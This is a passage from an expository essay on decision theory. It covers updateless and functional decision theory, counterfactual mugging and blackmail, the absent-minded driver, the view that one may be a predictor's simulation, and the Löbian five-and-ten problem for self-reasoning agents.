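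The principle also prevents the causal theorists who proposed it from answering "Why ain'cha rich?" by saying that evidential theorists have the same trouble. Evidential choosers end up poor when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, but they would have bound themselves to one-boxing before looking, so the principle excuses them. It doesn't excuse causal choosers when one box is opaque and the predictor made its forecast before they were born. Binding can't affect that forecast, so they take both boxes even if they can bind themselves.

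### Acting as if bound

Meacham's alternative, cohesive decision theory, tells people to do what they would have bound themselves to do, whether or not they ever had the chance. The chooser compares policies using her initial probabilities P₀ and initial utilities U₀:

value of π = Σ_w P₀(w if π) · U₀(w),

where w ranges over the ways the world might be. She then performs the act that the best policy prescribes for her present situation. This requires no earlier plan or promise. She can still respond to what she learns, because a policy can prescribe different acts for different evidence, but she doesn't use what she has learned to decide which policy is best. In a second version, she uses her current utilities, so she need not serve goals she has since given up.

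The theory permits Eve to stop taking pieces of the apple but never requires her to. She has no best policy, so Meacham allows any policy whose value is close enough to the upper limit of 1, and for every piece, some acceptable policy includes taking it. If she followed a different acceptable policy each time, she could still take the whole apple. McClennen's resolute chooser avoids this by sticking to the plan she actually made.

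Judging policies as if people will carry them out creates another problem. Meacham imagines an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Her best policy is to go and not drink, so according to cohesive decision theory she should go.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) has a similar structure but began with a question about programming. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai asks what an artificial agent's program S should output when its memories and sensory data are X. He represents the world as another program, which may run S in several places, including inside a predictor. The agent considers, for each possible output, what would happen throughout the world program if S gave that output on input X. It never uses X to rule out possible worlds and raise the probability of those that remain.

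An updateless agent can still learn in the ordinary sense. In one of Dai's examples, the agent watches someone draw balls from an urn containing five red and five white ones. Before each draw, it states a probability of red and is scored on accuracy. After one red ball, the best answer is 4/9, the same as conditioning would give. The agent finds it by working out which response to "one red ball so far" would score best across all the orders in which the balls could come out.

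Functional decision theory (FDT) works similarly. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an observation tells the chooser which output of her decision function she is selecting, but that she does not hold the observation fixed when she imagines a different output. So when she sees that a transparent box is full, she can reason that it would probably be empty if her function told her to take both boxes. They argue that if it is rational to commit to an act in advance, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if one had committed.

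### Counterfactual mugging

The best-known test of these theories is Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided it predicted that you would pay $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100. You had never heard of this game and will never meet Omega again.

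Before the toss, the two policies are worth

paying on tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

refusing on tails: $0.

After the toss, paying costs you $100 and gains you nothing. As with Maria's car insurance, what you receive after one observation depends on what you would do after the other.

A causal or evidential chooser's commitments depend on when she can make them. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes this for a case in which a predictor scans the chooser, simulates her from the scan, and only later reveals the result of the coin toss.

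| When she can commit herself | Causal chooser | Evidential chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | Pay | Pay |
| After the scan, before she learns the result | Refuse | Pay |
| After she learns that the coin landed tails | Refuse | Refuse |

Before the scan, a chooser can affect what the simulation does by committing herself. Afterward she cannot, so a causal chooser no longer has a reason to commit. An evidential chooser still treats her decision as evidence about the simulation, until she learns that no prize is available. An updateless chooser pays in every row. The table assumes that the chooser never suspects she might be the simulation, a possibility the next section discusses.

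### Blackmail

The updateless chooser gives money away in counterfactual mugging but keeps it in counterfactual blackmail, a problem from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014). A researcher has the source code of a wealthy artificial agent that trades on the stock market, and can predict perfectly what the agent will do. He has also written a computer virus that would crash the market, costing him and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the agent can stop it only by paying the researcher $100 million. The researcher is cautious, so he will release the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay.

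Once the virus is out, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million, so agents who follow causal or evidential decision theory pay. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent with a policy of refusing loses nothing, because the researcher never releases the virus.

Refusing can be the best policy even if the researcher often makes mistakes. Suppose the loss is exactly $150 million and the researcher wrongly releases the virus against a refusing agent with probability e. Refusing then costs 150e million dollars on average, which is less than the $100 million demanded if e is below 2/3. In a version by Yudkowsky and Soares, the demand is only $1,000 and the threatened loss is $1,000,000, so refusing is best only if e is below 0.1 percent. At 0.09 percent, refusing costs $900 on average, and under FDT an agent who has actually received the threat should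 refuse and lose the million.

Choosing a policy is not enough in a variant that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail. The researcher copies the agent's original code, and the agent can then commit itself to refusing to pay before he decides whether to release the virus. He uses the old code to forecast whether the agent will do so. A causal agent declines to commit, because it reasons that nothing it does now can affect a forecast based on the old code, and that the commitment will only cost it money if he releases the virus. It might even pay up to $49 million to stop someone from imposing the commitment on it. UDT recommends refusing, because the agent and the researcher's model of it run the same program and so would reach the same decision. To reach this recommendation, UDT has to combine choosing a policy with supposing that the program has a different output.

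Evidential agents have a different weakness, which choosing policies does fix. Suppose an agent has a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who knows whether there is a scandal sends a message asking for $100 million in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. An evidential agent that reads the message treats paying as proof that there is no scandal, so it pays, even though paying has no effect on whether there is one. The policy of paying costs 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million on average, while refusing costs $0.6 million.

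The reasoning that favors ignoring threats can also favor carrying them out. An example on LessWrong is threatening to hunt down and beat a thief. Suppose a theft would cost Maria $50 and punishing the thief would cost her another $500. If her neighbor would steal with probability 0.5 when he expects her to let it go, and 0.01 when he expects her to punish him, then a policy of letting it go costs her $25 on average and a policy of punishing him costs $5.50. An updateless Maria would therefore punish him after a theft. If her neighbor were also updateless and had a policy of ignoring threats, these figures would no longer hold. Each would want the other to treat their policy as given, and choosing the best policy from an earlier standpoint does not settle whose policy should be treated that way.

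### Two copies with different numbers

Dai's first version of UDT chose its output for each input separately. He expected this to produce the best overall policy, since the program would account for how its output was connected with the outputs of its copies, but he later found a counterexample.

Omega copies an agent, gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2, and asks each to choose A or B. The copies can't communicate. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing otherwise.

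Suppose copy 1 assumes that if it answered "A" on seeing 1, the program would also answer "A" on seeing 2. By symmetry, if it answered "B", the other copy would also answer "B", so both answers are worth nothing. If copy 1 instead assumes that the other copy would give the opposite answer, both answers are worth $10, so it may as well pick "A". But copy 2 reasons the same way and also picks "A", so they get nothing.

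The revised version, UDT 1.1, sets its number aside and compares complete policies.

| Answer on seeing 1 | Answer on seeing 2 | Payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two policies tie for best, but both copies run the same program and so break the tie in the same way. If they settle on the second row, copy 1 looks up its number and answers "A", while copy 2 answers "B". In the notation of McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the program finds the mapping f that maximizes

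EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E),

where M(f, E) is the probability of world history E if the program implements f. It then returns f(X). It never has to calculate expected utility again if it remembers which mapping it chose.

The first version could succeed if it already believed that the copy with number 1 would answer "A" and the copy with number 2 would answer "B", but the theory doesn't supply that belief, and the wrong beliefs can sustain a bad policy. In an example from LessWrong, an agent sees the result of a coin toss and asks for either $10 or $20. It gets nothing if it would have asked for a different amount had the coin landed the other way. An agent that expects its counterpart to ask for $10 does best to ask for $10 as well, whereas UDT 1.1 asks for $20. The same problem arises with Maria's lockers.

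This repair relies on the copies having the same program and goals. It does not cover how agents with different programs or goals should coordinate. Meacham sketches a version of his theory that assigns a policy to every possible agent, but this version assumes there is a single correct set of starting probabilities for everyone.

### Paying for nothing

Nesov himself raised the obvious objection to paying Omega. The coin has already landed, and you know that paying now brings you nothing, because you would have received the $10,000 only if it had landed the other way. The ordinary reason to take the gamble applies only to someone who doesn't know how the coin landed.

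A common reply in the comments on Nesov's post is that you should want to be the sort of person who pays, and that such people pay when the time comes. The reply moves from a good disposition to a rational act, a step that Gauthier defended and Parfit rejected. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz resists this step for Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. He grants that one-boxers end up richer but still thinks it rational to take both boxes.

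Another commenter offers a more ordinary case. While you are out, a lottery company comes by with its last two tickets, one of which will win $10,000. Your neighbor Bob buys one for you for $100, and it loses. When he asks for his $100 back, you seem to owe it to him, although the ticket is now worthless. Unlike Omega, however, Bob spent his own money to give you a real chance and will go on living next to you, so the intuition that you should repay him may not carry over to Omega.

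A symmetrical version of the mugging better supports choosing policies. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and afterward gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who always pay gain $9,900 for certain, and people who always refuse gain nothing. But the payers here are rewarded in the actual world, so an evidential chooser could pay simply because paying is evidence that she would have paid in the other case. That evidence would be weaker if Omega asked for $100 on heads and $200 on tails, since she might pay one and not the other. A policy of paying both would still guarantee at least $9,800. The example shows that what one would have done can matter a great deal, but in Nesov's original case whoever pays gets nothing in return.

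More recently, *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* has proposed keeping the practical recommendations but justifying them by something outside decision theory, roughly "cooperating with your past self". This makes paying the $100 easier to understand, since you do it for the sake of an earlier aim, much as you might keep a promise to a friend who has died. But if you care about this, your utilities should already reflect it, as with resolute choice. Otherwise you need some other reason to pay, and your past self never asked you to.

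### Bomb

William MacAskill's critique of FDT contains a case with much higher stakes. Maria has to take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but she can see a bomb in it that will burn her to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because it forecast that she would take the right-hand box. If it had forecast that she would take the left-hand box, it would have left that box empty. Its error rate was only one in a trillion trillion. Maria is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict her behavior again.

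Under FDT, she should take the left-hand box. Suppose she values her life at $10 million. Judged before the forecast, the policy of taking the left-hand box has an expected cost of 10⁻²⁴ × $10,000,000 = $10⁻¹⁷, while the policy of taking the right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand policy is therefore better unless she values her life at more than $10²⁶. MacAskill thinks it is plainly irrational for her to burn to death to save $100 when she can see the bomb.

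Defenders of FDT can reply that almost nobody with the left-hand policy will ever see a bomb. A trillion trillion such people would save $100 each, and on average one of them would die. The same reasoning favors paying Omega, so someone who accepts it there needs a reason to reject it here. But it supports the policy as a whole, and Maria already knows that she is the exception. The case challenges anyone whose reason for paying Omega is that $100 is a small sum to lose for a principle, since Maria would lose her life.

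She could also doubt the story. If she is about to take the left-hand box and sees a bomb in it, it may be more likely that the predictor was never so good than that an almost perfect predictor made a mistake. An updateless chooser can allow for this from the start. Given how she values her life, paying $100 is the better policy if she initially thinks there is more than a 1 in 100,000 chance that the left-hand box contains a bomb even though she would take it. A sensible person would probably approach any real box with a bomb in it this way. This doesn't answer MacAskill, who stipulates that she is certain of the error rate, but it shows how much the recommendation depends on the initial probabilities.

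### Which earlier standpoint?

An updateless chooser needs probabilities from before her observations, and Meacham considers three sets that his own theory could use. She could use the first probabilities she ever had, but he finds it arbitrary to give those a special role. She could also use the initial probabilities of an ideal person in her situation. He prefers a related option, "ur-priors", which are the probabilities she ought to have if she had no evidence. If different ur-priors can be reasonable, two people with the same evidence and goals could disagree about whether to pay Omega without either making a mistake.

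The best policy depends on which predictors you might meet, as well as on the coin. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose you will meet exactly one of the two, and that it will be No-mega with probability p. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. If you are extremely unlikely to meet either, both values shrink by the same factor and the threshold stays the same. But you then have to compare two tiny probabilities, with little evidence about either.

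Another commenter turns this into a dilemma. If you choose your policy as you would have before knowing which predictor you would meet, the answer depends on p. If you choose it after learning that you have met Omega and that the coin landed tails, you should refuse. The usual argument for paying seems to use a standpoint in between, where you know that the predictor is Omega but not how the coin landed. Defenders of UDT reply that they do use the earlier standpoint, and that Omega deserves more weight than No-mega. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the $4,950 figure.

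Going back further also means giving up mathematical knowledge. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with the question of whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. Before you work it out, you might give each answer a probability of 1/2. Once you learn that the digit is odd, you know that the case in which Omega would have rewarded you was never possible. An updateless agent could still follow the policy it would have chosen before it knew the digit. But it needs mathematics to work out what its policies would lead to, so it can't ignore everything it has calculated. UDT does not yet have a settled rule for which calculations to ignore.

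### Possibilities you had not thought of

Nobody can list every situation that a policy would have to cover. Most people had never considered a game like Omega's before they heard about it, so they had never given it a probability. Meacham's ur-priors avoid this problem only because they are idealized to cover possibilities that an actual person has not thought of.

One response is to keep to the policies you chose for the possibilities you had considered, and to decide by ordinary updating when something else turns up. This is manageable, but you would refuse Omega the first time and wish you had heard of the game sooner. The alternative is to ask which policy you would have chosen if you had known that the possibility existed but not whether it was actual. Recent discussions of UDT call this "open-minded updatelessness". Someone who takes this approach would pay Omega even after hearing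 of the game for the first time.

The difficulty is that Maria has to come up with the earlier probability after the fact, often relying on claims made by someone who wants her money. Any stranger can say that he would have given her $10,000 if a coin had landed heads. She can protect herself by adopting a policy of paying only people who have shown that they can predict her and that they reward those who would pay. But she has to use what she has learned about people and frauds to judge how often frauds would pass that test. An open-minded chooser must therefore use some of what she has learned to set her earlier probabilities, while leaving out the fact that the coin landed tails.

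## What if you cannot tell which of your choices you are making?

The best acts make up the best policy under certain premises, one of which is perfect memory. The example of Maria's lockers showed how a forgetful person can settle into a poor plan. A harder problem arises when a forgetful person can't tell whether she has already made the choice she now faces. If a predictor forecasts someone's choice by simulating her, she is in a similar position, because she may be the simulation.

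### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a man sitting in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. To get home, he has to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed another. He knows this about himself.

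His plan has to give the same instruction at both exits. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1, so no fixed instruction gets him home, but he can do better by randomizing. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3. Even tossing a fair coin at each exit is worth 1.25.

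Now suppose he has adopted the best plan and sees an exit. In three trips he will on average reach the first exit three times and the second exit twice, so he believes with probability 3/5 that this is the first. He then reconsiders what to do from here on. If this is the first exit, continuing with probability p from now on is worth 4p − 3p². If it is the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. Together, these give

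W(p) = 3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p).

This expected payoff is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 at p = 2/3. He seems to have a reason to drop his plan, although he always knew he would reach an exit and his preferences haven't changed. Yet a driver who continued with probability 1/3 at every exit would average only 1 per trip, instead of the plan's 4/3.

He would not stay at 1/3 either. A driver with that plan is at the first exit with probability 3/4, and repeating the calculation changes his probability of continuing to 1/2, then to 5/12. The only plan that the calculation does not change is continuing with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19 when judged from the bar.

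### Holding the other choice fixed

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and at an exit, but deny any inconsistency. They argue that at one exit he can decide only what to do there. He knows that the same reasoning will lead him to the same choice at the other exit, but he can coordinate the two choices only before he sets out. He should therefore take his behavior at the other exit as given.

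Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit. The values of his two acts are then

exit now: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

continue now: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

Neither act is better, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. If he expected to continue with some other probability q, his belief that this is the first exit would be 1/(1 + q), and continuing would be better than exiting by

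(4 − 6q) / (1 + q).

This is positive when q is below 2/3 and negative when q is above it, so 2/3 is the only stable plan. The numerator is also the slope of V, the rate at which the plan's value rises as the driver continues more often. The denominator is the average number of exits he faces per trip. When he compares two acts at one exit, he is in effect checking whether a slightly different policy would have been better.

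The apparent paradox arises because the calculation that recommended 1/3 mixes the two levels. If he is at the first exit, it treats his present choice as a new policy that also governs the second exit. If he is at the second exit, it assumes that he passed the first under the old policy. But whatever reasoning he follows now, he would also have followed at the first exit. If he varies the whole policy, its value is V and he should choose 2/3. If he varies only the present act, he finds nothing better than the plan. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz likewise concludes in *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) that the danger of abandoning the plan is only apparent.

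### What is still disputed

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), replying to critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, call the assumptions behind this solution plausible but not compelling. They ask why the driver should think that changing his mind now is no evidence of what he will do at the next exit, where his circumstances will be identical. Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, make the same objection, because the driver is the same person and reasons the same way at both exits.

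An evidential driver would agree with them, and would treat his present choice as evidence about the other one. If he also revises his belief about where he is to fit each plan he considers, the value of continuing with probability p becomes

[(4p − 3p²) + p(4 − 3p)] / (1 + p) = (8p − 6p²) / (1 + p),

which is highest at about 0.53. Milano and Perea reach this answer by a different route. They argue that the driver does learn something at an exit, namely that he isn't already on the road to the dangerous area. On their view he should choose 2/3 if he has to commit himself in the bar and 0.53 if he can decide at the wheel, and neither choice is irrational. They also show that, in their model, any other way of updating would let someone offer him a set of bets that he would accept and that would be sure to lose him money.

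From the bar, though, continuing with probability 0.53 is worth only about 1.28. A commenter on Wei Dai's post *The absent minded driver* gives what seems to be the right diagnosis. An average over exits counts a trip twice if it reaches both, although the trip has only one payoff. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out that the same double counting makes the driver value the best plan at 4/3 in the bar and at 8/5 on reaching an exit. The double counting can occur even when there is no choice to make. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry describe a car that has probability 1/2 of leaving at each exit it reaches. Before the trip, a passenger thinks it will leave at the first exit with probability 1/2, but on seeing an exit she lowers this to 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

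A driver with nothing to randomize with has no stable plan. If he expects always to continue, he is equally likely to be at either exit, so exiting is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. If he expects always to exit, this must be the first exit, and he should continue. Always continuing is still the best fixed plan. Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is strongest in this case, because they don't see why rationality should require a randomizing device. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) proves that a stable choice always exists with randomization, in games with any number of players.

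A stable plan need not be a good one. Suppose the first exit is worth 1, the second 0 and the motel 2. The best plan is then always to continue, which is worth 2. But a driver who expects always to exit will think he is at the first exit and that continuing would only take him to the second, where he would get 0, so he exits and gets 1. Continuing with probability 1/4 is also stable, because exiting and continuing are both worth 0.8 at an exit. Judged from the bar, this plan is worth 0.875, less than any other. Aumann and colleagues can answer that the driver should coordinate on the best plan before he sets out, but this requires comparing policies.

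In *The absent minded driver*, Dai asks why the driver shouldn't simply work out the best plan again at each exit and follow it, as updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends. This works with or without a randomizing device, and the driver never has to ask which exit he is at. Some readers of the post found that unsatisfying, because his location seems relevant to what he should do.

Piccione and Rubinstein also devised a version in which the driver can set a policy at the wheel. A computer program decides for him at each exit, using the best plan. At each exit he can replace it, for the rest of the trip, with a program that continues with some other probability, say 1/3. If he assumes that he kept the original program at any earlier exit and would keep it at any later one, switching is worth 1.8 and keeping it 1.6. But he now has a new option, since switching at the first exit also settles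 what happens at the second. The best plan with this option is to switch a quarter of the time, which is worth 1.375 from the bar, whereas always switching is worth 1. If he expects to follow the best plan, switching and keeping the original program are again equally good at the wheel. The new option therefore gives him a better policy without bringing back the conflict.

### You may be the simulation

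Suppose Newcomb's predictor forecasts Maria's choice by running a detailed simulation of her facing the two boxes. Functionalism holds that mental states depend on how a system works, not on what it is made of. If so, the simulated Maria is conscious and can't tell that she is simulated, so the real Maria can't be sure that she is real.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give the calculation for a causal chooser who thinks each possibility equally likely. If she is in the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If she is the real chooser, it costs her $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by

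0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

Maria should take one box if she thinks there is more than a 1 in 1,001 chance that she is the simulation. This assumes that the simulated Maria cares how much money the real one gets. If she cared only about her own experiences, she would have no such reason to take one box.

Wyeth says he would one-box because he sees about a 50 percent chance that he is in a simulation. If he knew he was not in one, he would take both boxes. He adds that this argument doesn't apply to a predictor that reads the answer directly from his neurons.

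Neal also favors taking one box when the predictor simulates the chooser, but he adds that the chooser may do best to randomize if the predictor runs several somewhat unreliable simulations. The simulation argument for taking one box does not apply to Neal's category-based predictors, because they run no simulation that the chooser might be.

The simulation argument also applies to counterfactual mugging, where Omega asks for $100 after the coin lands tails. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, Omega simulates a chooser who hears that it landed tails. A causal chooser who hears "tails" may then be the simulation. If she gives this a probability of 0.5, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, which is also what the policy of paying was worth before the toss. She can pay without being updateless, but only if she doubts that the coin landed tails.

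### How likely is it that you are the simulation?

If the predictor is right only 75 percent of the time, a chooser needs a further assumption about how to divide her belief. Cooper and colleagues model this predictor with a coin toss. On heads, it decides at random whether to fill the box. On tails, it simulates the chooser and fills the box if she takes one box there. This has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which an experimenter wakes someone once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and erases her memory in between.

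The chooser can divide her belief in two common ways. In "thirding", she weights each place she might be by how often it occurs, as the driver did with his exits. She is equally likely to be the real chooser after heads, the real chooser after tails or the simulation, so her probability of being the simulation is 1/3. In "halfing", she keeps heads and tails at 1/2 each and splits the tails half equally between the real chooser and the simulation, so that probability is 1/4. One-boxing is better by about $332,667 with thirding and by $249,250 with halfing.

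Both answers favor one box here, but only thirding makes the driver's best plan stable. With halfing, he would assign probability 2/3 to being at the first exit. Continuing would then be worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so he would abandon the plan. Thirding works because it weights each place by how often a chooser reaches it, so a causal comparison of acts has the same sign as the slope of the policy's value. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that causal decision theory (CDT) with thirding allows every policy that is best ex ante, meaning as judged before the choice, whenever the only connection is between exact copies of the chooser.

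### Which predictions can be recast as simulations?

Cooper and colleagues ask how far this result extends to predictors and lookalikes that are not exact copies. They describe the connection with a function F, such that if the agent takes an act with probability p, the predictor or lookalike behaves as though that probability were F(p). For a perfect predictor F(p) = p, and for the 75 percent predictor F(p) = 1/4 + p/2. They then look for ways to treat F as the result of simulations.

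| How the simulations reproduce F | When this is possible |
|---|---|
| Exactly, with a fixed number of simulated choices | F is a polynomial in the probabilities of the acts that can be written without negative coefficients |
| Approximately, with more and more simulated choices | F is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps |
| Correctly for small changes to the policy the agent expects to follow | F is differentiable, meaning that it has a definite slope everywhere |

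If F has an exact or local model, CDT with thirding allows every policy that is best ex ante. With approximate models, some sequence of the policies that CDT allows approaches the best ones. Cooper and colleagues also give a version without simulations, in which the agent gives more weight to being a predictor whose behavior responds more strongly to her policy. This version also requires F to be differentiable, and it allows the same policies as the local simulations.

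"Best ex ante" is meant evidentially here, so it includes every connection between the policy and the forecast, even when the policy comes too late to affect it.

The method can fail if F has a jump. Suppose a predictor works out Maria's exact probability of one-boxing and fills the opaque box only if it is at least 1/2. Her best policy is to toss a fair coin, which is worth $1,000,500 on average. As a causal chooser, she will toss the coin only if both acts look equally good to her, which requires exactly the right beliefs about whether she might be part of the forecast. If the transparent box held $2,000 instead, the fair coin would still be best, but she would need different beliefs, and her beliefs about who she is should not depend on the size of the prize.

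Cooper and colleagues prove a stronger result: in some problems with a jump, no reasonable beliefs about who or where one is would make CDT allow the single best policy. To be reasonable in their sense, an agent must give some probability to being any exact copy of herself that might exist, and must think that her choosing an act makes that copy more likely to choose it. She must also give no probability to being in a situation that can't occur. Their positive results also assume that anyone who randomizes does so independently each time, and they show that this assumption is necessary too.

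Even where the recasting works, Maria may have no good reason to believe it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that if something is sure to act exactly as she does, perhaps she should regard it as a copy of herself, however it works inside. This has some appeal for a detailed model of her reasoning, but much less for a table of heights and birthplaces, which doesn't resemble a person deliberating. The approach also differs from functional decision theory (FDT), in which one decision affects both the forecast and the act, because here Maria affects only one of them and doesn't know which.

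### Allowed but not singled out

In these results, CDT allows a policy if it is ratifiable, meaning that an agent who expects to follow it finds no act better than the ones it prescribes. Several policies can be ratifiable, and Cooper and colleagues give an example in which the worst policy is ratifiable.

Dorothea and her twin Theodora are in a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora chooses twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Dorothea models each of Theodora's choices as the result of three simulations of herself, Dorothea. In this model, Theodora does what most of the simulations do with probability 5/6, and the opposite otherwise.

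Dorothea could be the real Dorothea or any of the six simulations, so by thirding she gives probability 6/7 to being simulated. If she expects to defect for certain, changing one simulated choice can't change the majority, so she has no reason to cooperate. The same reasoning rules out cooperating for certain. If she expects to randomize, her choice might decide the majority, and at two probabilities of cooperating, both options are equally good.

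| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Her average payoff | Does CDT allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes |
| 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

Cooperating with probability 0.88 is the best policy, and cooperating with probability 0.36 is the worst. CDT allows both because the policy's value has zero slope at each, and comparing single acts cannot distinguish a maximum from a minimum. To choose 0.88 over 0.36, Dorothea has to compare the policies themselves.

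## Why do agents that reason about their own choice run into contradictions?

An agent can also run into problems by knowing too much about its own choices, unlike the absent-minded driver, who knows too little. A program that can read its own code may be able to work out what it will do before it acts. It then has to compare that act with one it is certain not to perform.

### The five-and-ten problem

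In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant describe a program, A, that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It searches for proofs of statements of the form

if A takes $5, it gets x, and if A takes $10, it gets y,

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If A finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The universe simply pays A whatever bill it takes, and A has access to the code for both itself and the universe.

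One would expect A to find no reason to take the $5. Yet if it searches for long enough, it always does. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems that can handle ordinary arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic:

If the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P.

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because a reliable system would seem able to assert this about any statement. If P is a contradiction, the theorem implies that a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that this is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

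*The Unprovability of Consistency* sets out three properties of provability that the proof of Löb's theorem uses. First, if the system proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. Second, the system can prove that the first property always holds. Third, it can prove that if "if A, then B" and A are both provable, B is provable too. The proof starts with a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P", and with the assumption that the system proves "if P is provable, then P is true".

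1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable, and so is "L is provable". Together they make P provable.
2. By assumption, P is true if it is provable. So if L is provable, P is true.
3. The system has now proved "if L is provable, then P", which is equivalent to L. So L is provable.
4. From lines 2 and 3, the system proves P.

In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the statement "if A takes $5, it gets $5, and if A takes $10, it gets $0".

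1. Suppose P has a proof that A's search would reach.
2. A finds a proof of a statement with x greater than y, so it takes the $5.
3. The universe pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. A does not take the $10. In formal logic, an "if–then" statement is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. The second half of P is therefore true as well.
5. So if P is provable, it is true.
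6. This reasoning uses only the two pieces of code and elementary logic, so the system can carry it out. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
7. A finds the proof and takes the $5.

Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of the proof, but A has to stop searching at some point. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a bounded version of the theorem, under which a finite search succeeds if its limit is high enough. The paper puts the same kind of self-fulfilling proof to better use, showing that two copies of a program will cooperate.

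### True but useless

P is true, since A takes the $5 and gets $5. The second half of P is true only because A doesn't take the $10, and "if A takes $10, it gets $1,000,000" and "if A takes $10, it gets $10" are true for the same reason. None of these statements helps A choose, because A needs to know what it would get if it took the $10.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking will not correct the mistake, because A's reliance on the proof makes P true, and nothing A later observes will contradict it. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) describes a similar hazard for anyone whose policy is to endorse a claim after verifying that it would be true if they endorsed it. By Löb's theorem, they will endorse it.

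A's code is biased, since it takes the $10 by default and looks only for reasons to take the $5. A fairer program could search through proofs from shortest to longest and act on the first one that shows what taking each bill would yield. It would take the $10 here, because the sensible proof is very short. But if someone rewrote the universe's code to do the same thing in a way that was harder to analyze, a spurious proof might be the shortest.

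The contradiction comes from mixing two levels. From outside, a designer can imagine putting different programs into the universe and comparing what they earn. This compares agents, and each program has only one output. A tries to make the same comparison from inside, with only one program to consider. It treats its output as a fixed fact about its code when it proves P, but as still open when it uses P to choose a bill.

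People rarely have this problem. Maria may know that she will take the $10, and if she imagines taking the $5, she may think she would have to be blind to do it. This odd prediction does no harm because she is already taking the better bill. A never takes the better bill because it makes an equally odd prediction about taking it.

### Conditioning on an act you will not perform

The same trouble arises with probabilities. If Maria is certain that she won't take the $5, the probability of any outcome given that she takes it is

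P(outcome | take $5) = P(outcome and take $5) / P(take $5) = 0/0,

which is undefined. An ideal Bayesian reasoner assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, so one that knows its own code and inputs will be certain of its act. Evidential decision theory (EDT) then gives no value to the alternatives.

A little uncertainty makes the probabilities defined, but not necessarily sensible. Suppose a robot earns $5 by going left and $10 by going right. It always goes left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. This has probability 0.001 and would cost $100. The evidential values are

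left: $5

right: $10 − $100 = −$90.

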